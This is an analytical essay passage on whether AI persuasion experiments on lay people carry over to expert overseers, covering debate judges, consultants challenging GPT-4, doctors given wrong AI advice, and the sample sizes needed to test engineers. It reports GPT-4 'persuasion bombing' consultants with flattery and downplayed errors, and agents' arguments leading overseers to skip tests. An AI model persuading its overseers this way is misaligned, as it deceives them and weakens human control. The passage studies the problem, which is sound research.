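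The newer experiments also show that models can respond to debate differently from people and from one another. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = .068) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer could therefore conclude that debate helps, has no effect or does serious harm, depending on which of these models it used as the judge.

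A model judge could help screen large numbers of arguments if researchers first compared its judgments with those of the kind of people it is meant to represent, using the same cases. They would need to compare false acceptance separately from overall accuracy, because two judges can make the same number of mistakes but wrongly accept different arguments.

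## Carrying results over to expert overseers

Lay judges, like model judges, are proxies for the people who oversee AI systems. Researchers have run few persuasion tests on the professionals who approve code or sign off on safety evidence, so the closest findings come mostly from studies of consultants and doctors.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT, Steven Randazzo of Harvard and their colleagues logged every exchange, including 4,339 prompts, and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

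When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it more and more forcefully, a pattern that the working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader* calls "persuasion bombing". It first added statistics and analysis that supported its original conclusion. If a consultant kept pressing, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. For instance, it admitted errors but described them as minor, or pointed out that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data.

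An engineer who asks her coding agent whether it is sure might get similar replies. But the study catalogs the model's replies without measuring how they affected the consultants' verdicts. To measure that, the researchers would have had to randomly assign consultants to receive either these replies or plainer ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the team's article for managers, claims only that the flood of data "could" overwhelm consultants and convince them to override their own judgment.

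Even the link between harder challenges and stronger persuasion is difficult to interpret. Many of the prompts asked the model to clarify or justify its answer, and a model that has to justify its answer will produce more arguments for it. Downes (2026), a critic of the study, similarly argues that language models just imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. He also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doubts that the investment task has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a consultant who gave in to the model may not have made a mistake.

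The number of participants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244. The 72 may be the participants who tried to check the model's output, as Walsh describes them.

Models can also defer too easily. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared the diagnoses models made alone with those they made after a clinician gave them expert or deliberately misleading input. Such input could make the diagnoses better or worse. If an agent may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, the engineer can learn little from its reply to a challenge and would do better to run the code.

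### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers have long studied what happens when a machine's advice is wrong. They often attribute the resulting errors to automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes this bias as the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. This form of over-reliance need not involve persuasion.

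*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several trials with doctors, including one in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. This suggests that at least part of the harm came from the recommendations alone. But the explanations only highlighted part of a scan and couldn't answer objections as an AI can in conversation, so we can't tell from this result how much harm a good argument would add.

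*AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. We would need separate agreement rates for correct and incorrect diagnoses to tell whether this weakened the physicians' judgment.

Some of the better-known trials measure whether AI helps doctors on average, but a tool that does so can still lead them to accept particular wrong answers. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial by the same team, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower.

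Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked separately at right and wrong advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. Physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their original answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

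The most informative cases are those in which the physician and the AI couldn't both be right:

| | AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | AI wrong, physician right at first: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 35% (17 of 48) |
| Physician judged at least one citation supportive | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Physician judged no citation supportive | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

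When a citation seemed to support the AI, physicians gave up a right answer almost as readily as they corrected a wrong one. This is worrying for oversight because experts often check an AI's claim by looking at the evidence it offers.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign how supportive the citations were. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to switch. The key figure of 65% also comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 83%.

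The AI in this study gave only the letter of its chosen answer, so any persuasion beyond that of the answer itself came from the passages it had selected. A coding agent does something similar when it quotes documentation or a test log. Since no group saw the AI's answer without citations, we can't tell how much the passages added to the effect of the answer alone. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the two effects by showing both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that merely match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

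Harm from wrong advice can look negligible when the AI is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. They did harm by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the rate among its wrong predictions was 10%. The 10% is a better guide to how well pathologists resist wrong advice than the 0.2%, which measures how much harm this particular AI did.

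Neither the RLHF experiment with programming students nor the experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed revisions isolates the effect of an AI's argument.

### Patients who consulted a chatbot first

An AI can also influence an expert without speaking to her. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered randomly selected patients at a large Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 visits.

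Nobody told the chatbot to argue for a particular treatment, but it was more cautious about medication than about diagnostic tests. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' wish to avoid legal liability.

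The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Among patients of the same doctors, being offered the chatbot lowered the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients who received the offer used the chatbot. If the offer affected only those users, its effects on them were about six times as large, at 27 and 16 points.

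The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who emphasized their own authority. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign openness, and the more open doctors may differ in other ways.

It isn't clear that anyone persuaded these doctors. A doctor who still thinks an antibiotic is worthwhile might leave it out because the patient doesn't want it. The doctors didn't change how they treated patients who had no access to the chatbot, and the differences disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. This suggests they were accommodating particular patients rather than revising their views. The experiment also can't show whether the new decisions were better, since it had no correct answer for each patient.

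Still, it is rare evidence from experts making real decisions in their normal work. An engineer could face the same kind of pressure if the agent convinced her manager that a fix was urgent. An experiment that recorded only her conversations with the agent would miss that pressure.

### Prior knowledge as an effect modifier

None of these studies gave experts and lay people the same test, so they can't show how much expertise protects against persuasion. An alternative is to check whether knowledge is an effect modifier in a large study of lay people. An effect modifier is a feature of the person, claim or setting that makes a persuasive effect larger or smaller. If knowledge is one, results for the most knowledgeable participants might give some idea of how experts would respond.

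Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 such features of their participants in the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. After a correction for the number of tests, only the participant's starting attitude and prior knowledge of the policy still changed the AI's lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

It is tempting to conclude that knowledge cuts AI persuasion by about a quarter. But these figures are leads over human persuaders, and the AI's own effect is its lead plus the humans' effect. Some invented numbers for the humans' effect show what the same two leads could mean:

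| Humans' effect, less knowledge | Humans' effect, more knowledge | AI's effect, less knowledge | AI's effect, more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12.0 | 13.4 |

Knowledge slightly reduces the AI's persuasive effect in the first row, nearly halves it in the second, and increases it in the third. Researchers studying overseers should therefore report the AI's effect relative to the control group at each level of knowledge.

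People who know more about a policy also differ in education, interest and confidence, so differences in how easily they are persuaded may not be due to knowledge. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning knowledge. For example, they could give a randomly chosen half of a group of engineers a two-hour introduction to an unfamiliar program, then have the whole group review the same fixes.

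General expertise may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade, but people who were more confident about the particular question were. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found something similar with 130 younger and older adults in Japan, who judged two moral dilemmas and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their judgments. About a third reversed their judgment in each dilemma. Those who had been less confident or had found the dilemma harder were more likely to reverse, while general trust in AI and experience with language models didn't predict who would. Moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study can't measure false acceptance. But its results suggest that a person's confidence about a particular question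 and how hard she finds it matter more than her general attitude to the technology.

### Reweighting a lay result

Suppose that a study has measured the AI's effect separately for people with different levels of knowledge. A standard calculation then carries the result over to a group with a different mix:

target effect = sum over types of (effect for that type × its share in the target group)

Suppose the effect is a rise in false acceptance of 20 percentage points among people with little knowledge, 10 points among people with some and 4 points among people with a lot. (These are invented numbers.) A sample of the public might contain 50%, 40% and 10% of each type, so its average effect is:

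(20 × 0.50) + (10 × 0.40) + (4 × 0.10) = 14.4 points

In a group of experts, 20% might have some knowledge and 80% a lot. The same calculation then gives an effect of 5.2 points. Applying the lay result directly to these experts would overstate the effect almost threefold.

The answer changes if the experts are judging claims beyond their own competence. An engineer who has written payment software for ten years may know little about encryption. An expert's type depends on how much she knows relative to the claim she is judging, so the same person can belong to different types for different claims.

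| Knowledge relative to the claim | Effect (points) | Share of lay people | Share of experts, familiar claims | Share of experts, claims beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20 | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Some | 10 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| A lot | 4 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **Average effect** | | **14.4** | **5.2** | **15.4** |

In the last column, the experts are slightly easier to mislead than the public was in the original study. This case will matter more as AI systems take on work that their overseers couldn't do themselves. Debate researchers try to imitate that situation by hiding a text from the judge.

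This problem already arises in ordinary work, because people often ask an AI about things they don't know. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use language models for research tasks they had already planned. Participants ranged from PhD students to faculty members, but at least eight had worked on their topic for a year or less, so job titles would have been a poor guide to how much they knew about the claims they were checking. They had trouble checking the answers, partly because the models didn't make their sources clear or didn't represent them faithfully.

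A researcher could measure relative knowledge more directly by first asking each engineer to judge some similar fixes without any AI argument. If an engineer can't tell the good fixes from the bad ones, she has little knowledge relative to those claims, whatever her experience. The test fixes should differ from those in the main experiment, so that she doesn't answer from memory.

The formula gives the right answer only under strong conditions. The original study must include every type of person found in the target group. If nobody in a lay sample can read code, weighting its results cannot show how programmers respond. People of the same type must also respond alike in both groups. A hobbyist and an engineer might know the same amount about a program but trust the agent to different degrees. The definition of a type would then have to include trust.

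The task has to match the overseers' too, so reweighting can't make results from a study that used policy sliders apply to expert overseers. The calculation also needs to be repeated with the effect on true acceptance.

Even when these conditions hold, the result may be too imprecise to use. Suppose that 1,000 lay people each judge one wrong claim, and a random half see an argument for it. About 100 of them know a lot, and their answers make up 80% of the weight in the estimate for experts. With acceptance rates near 20%, the lay estimate of 14.4 points would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for the expert estimate of 5.2 points would be nearly 13, so the true effect on experts could be zero, or it could be larger than the effect on the public. Making the expert estimate as precise as the lay estimate would take about 6,500 lay participants.

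### What differs outside the laboratory

Most persuasion experiments deny participants the tools and colleagues that an engineer would normally have. Chanda and colleagues, for instance, told the physicians in their study not to consult other people or outside sources. Experiments on lay people therefore seem to overstate the risk for expert overseers, since a fluent argument for a broken fix will do little to persuade an engineer who has seen the program crash.

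That is probably right for a small fix with a good set of tests, provided she runs them. But an argument could also affect whether she runs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would accept half of all wrong fixes from reading the code alone, with or without an argument, and that running the tests catches 80% of those. She runs the tests 90% of the time without an argument, but with one she feels reassured and runs them only 50% of the time.

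false acceptance without the argument = 0.50 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 14%

false acceptance with the argument = 0.50 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.50) = 30%

The argument has more than doubled her false acceptance rate without making the code look better to her. An experiment that banned testing would have found no effect, because without tests she accepts half of the wrong fixes with or without the argument. Taking away tools can therefore hide a risk as well as exaggerate one. Experimenters should let engineers use their normal tools and record how much checking they do.

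Colleagues are most useful if they reach their own view. A second reviewer who reads the same explanation may make the same mistake, and one who hears it from a convinced colleague may be even less likely to object. Accountability should make people more careful, but it might also lead them to prefer the decision that is easiest to defend. An agent's detailed written explanation could make approval seem easier to defend.

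Other differences suggest that lay experiments understate the risk. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues talked to strangers, whereas an engineer may have relied on her agent for months. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that a good record can make her more likely to accept the agent's next wrong answer. If the agent wrote most of the program, she may also no longer know the code well enough to question a fix, and rejecting one might mean doing a day's work herself.

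The hospital experiment offers a little evidence on repeated exposure, since the doctors' habits didn't change after a month. But only half of each exposed doctor's patients were offered the chatbot, and 17% of those used it, so roughly one patient in twelve came in with its advice. An engineer who reads her agent's explanations all day would be exposed far more often than these doctors were.

These considerations suggest that lay results could misstate the risk in either direction. I expect them to overstate it when the engineer can test a claim with little effort and is in the habit of doing so, but they could easily understate it when no available test can settle the claim and it comes from an agent she has trusted for a long time. Training that warns her about persuasion may help, as disclosing a chatbot's intent did with policy attitudes, but she would still be unable to test such a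 claim.

### The cost of testing experts directly

Expert opinion can't yet establish whether these results carry over to expert overseers, because the eight researchers surveyed in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) disagreed about how persuadable AI laboratory staff would be. Direct experiments on experts could establish this, but experts are scarce and expensive.

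Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent's arguments raise false acceptance from 20% to 30%. It randomly assigns engineers to see wrong fixes with or without the arguments. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (statistical power). The required sample is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 judgments per group.

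If each engineer judged a single fix, the company would need about 580 engineers. It can recruit fewer by having each one judge several, but ten judgments by one person contain less information than ten judgments by different people, because a trusting engineer tends to accept everything. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the required number of judgments by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (judgments per person − 1) × within-person correlation

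In the study by Tamura and colleagues, 130 participants made two judgments each. The within-person correlation, which measures how alike one person's judgments are, was 0.227. This gave a design effect of 1.227, so the 260 judgments gave about as much information as 212 independent ones.

With ten wrong fixes per engineer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The company then needs about 550 judgments per group, which 55 engineers could supply.

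| Wrong fixes per engineer | Engineers per group, correlation 0.1 | Engineers per group, correlation 0.227 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 81 | 111 |
| 10 | 55 | 88 |
| 20 | 42 | 77 |

Each additional fix per engineer reduces the number of engineers needed by less. Even with unlimited fixes, the study would need about 29 engineers per group at a correlation of 0.1 and about 66 at 0.227.

These figures cover only wrong fixes. To test whether the arguments also help engineers recognize correct fixes, each engineer should judge about ten of those too. At 15 minutes per fix, 110 engineers would need 550 hours in total. If they earned the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, their time would cost £77,000. That is expensive for an academic team, but a company about to let an agent write most of its code could easily afford it.

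Detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples. If expertise reduced the rise in false acceptance to 5.2 points, as in the invented example, the company would need about 1,010 independent judgments per group, which would take about 190 engineers per group judging ten wrong fixes each. An experiment with 20 engineers that found no significant effect would therefore be poor evidence that experts are safe.

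A cheaper design shows each engineer some fixes with arguments and others without, in random order. Each engineer is then compared with herself, so differences in how trusting people are don't affect the comparison. With five wrong fixes of each kind per person and a correlation of 0.1, about 52 engineers would be enough, instead of 110. This assumes that the arguments affect everyone about equally and that seeing one fix doesn't influence how an engineer judges the next. The second assumption is doubtful, because quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues became more resistant after seeing the AI argue for wrong answers.

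The company also has to decide how many of the fixes should be wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or two per physician. This proportion is more realistic than an even split, but at a correlation of 0.1, two wrong fixes per person would require about 160 experts in each group. Making half of the fixes wrong reduces this to 55, but engineers may notice the high failure rate and become more careful than they would be at work. The company could check this by giving a small additional group mostly correct fixes.

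The choice of fixes limits what the company can conclude, however many people take part. If all 110 engineers judge the same ten broken fixes, the experiment measures only how well the agent argues for those ten, and one unusually convincing case could account for much of the result. A better design would give each engineer a random ten from a set of a hundred broken fixes.
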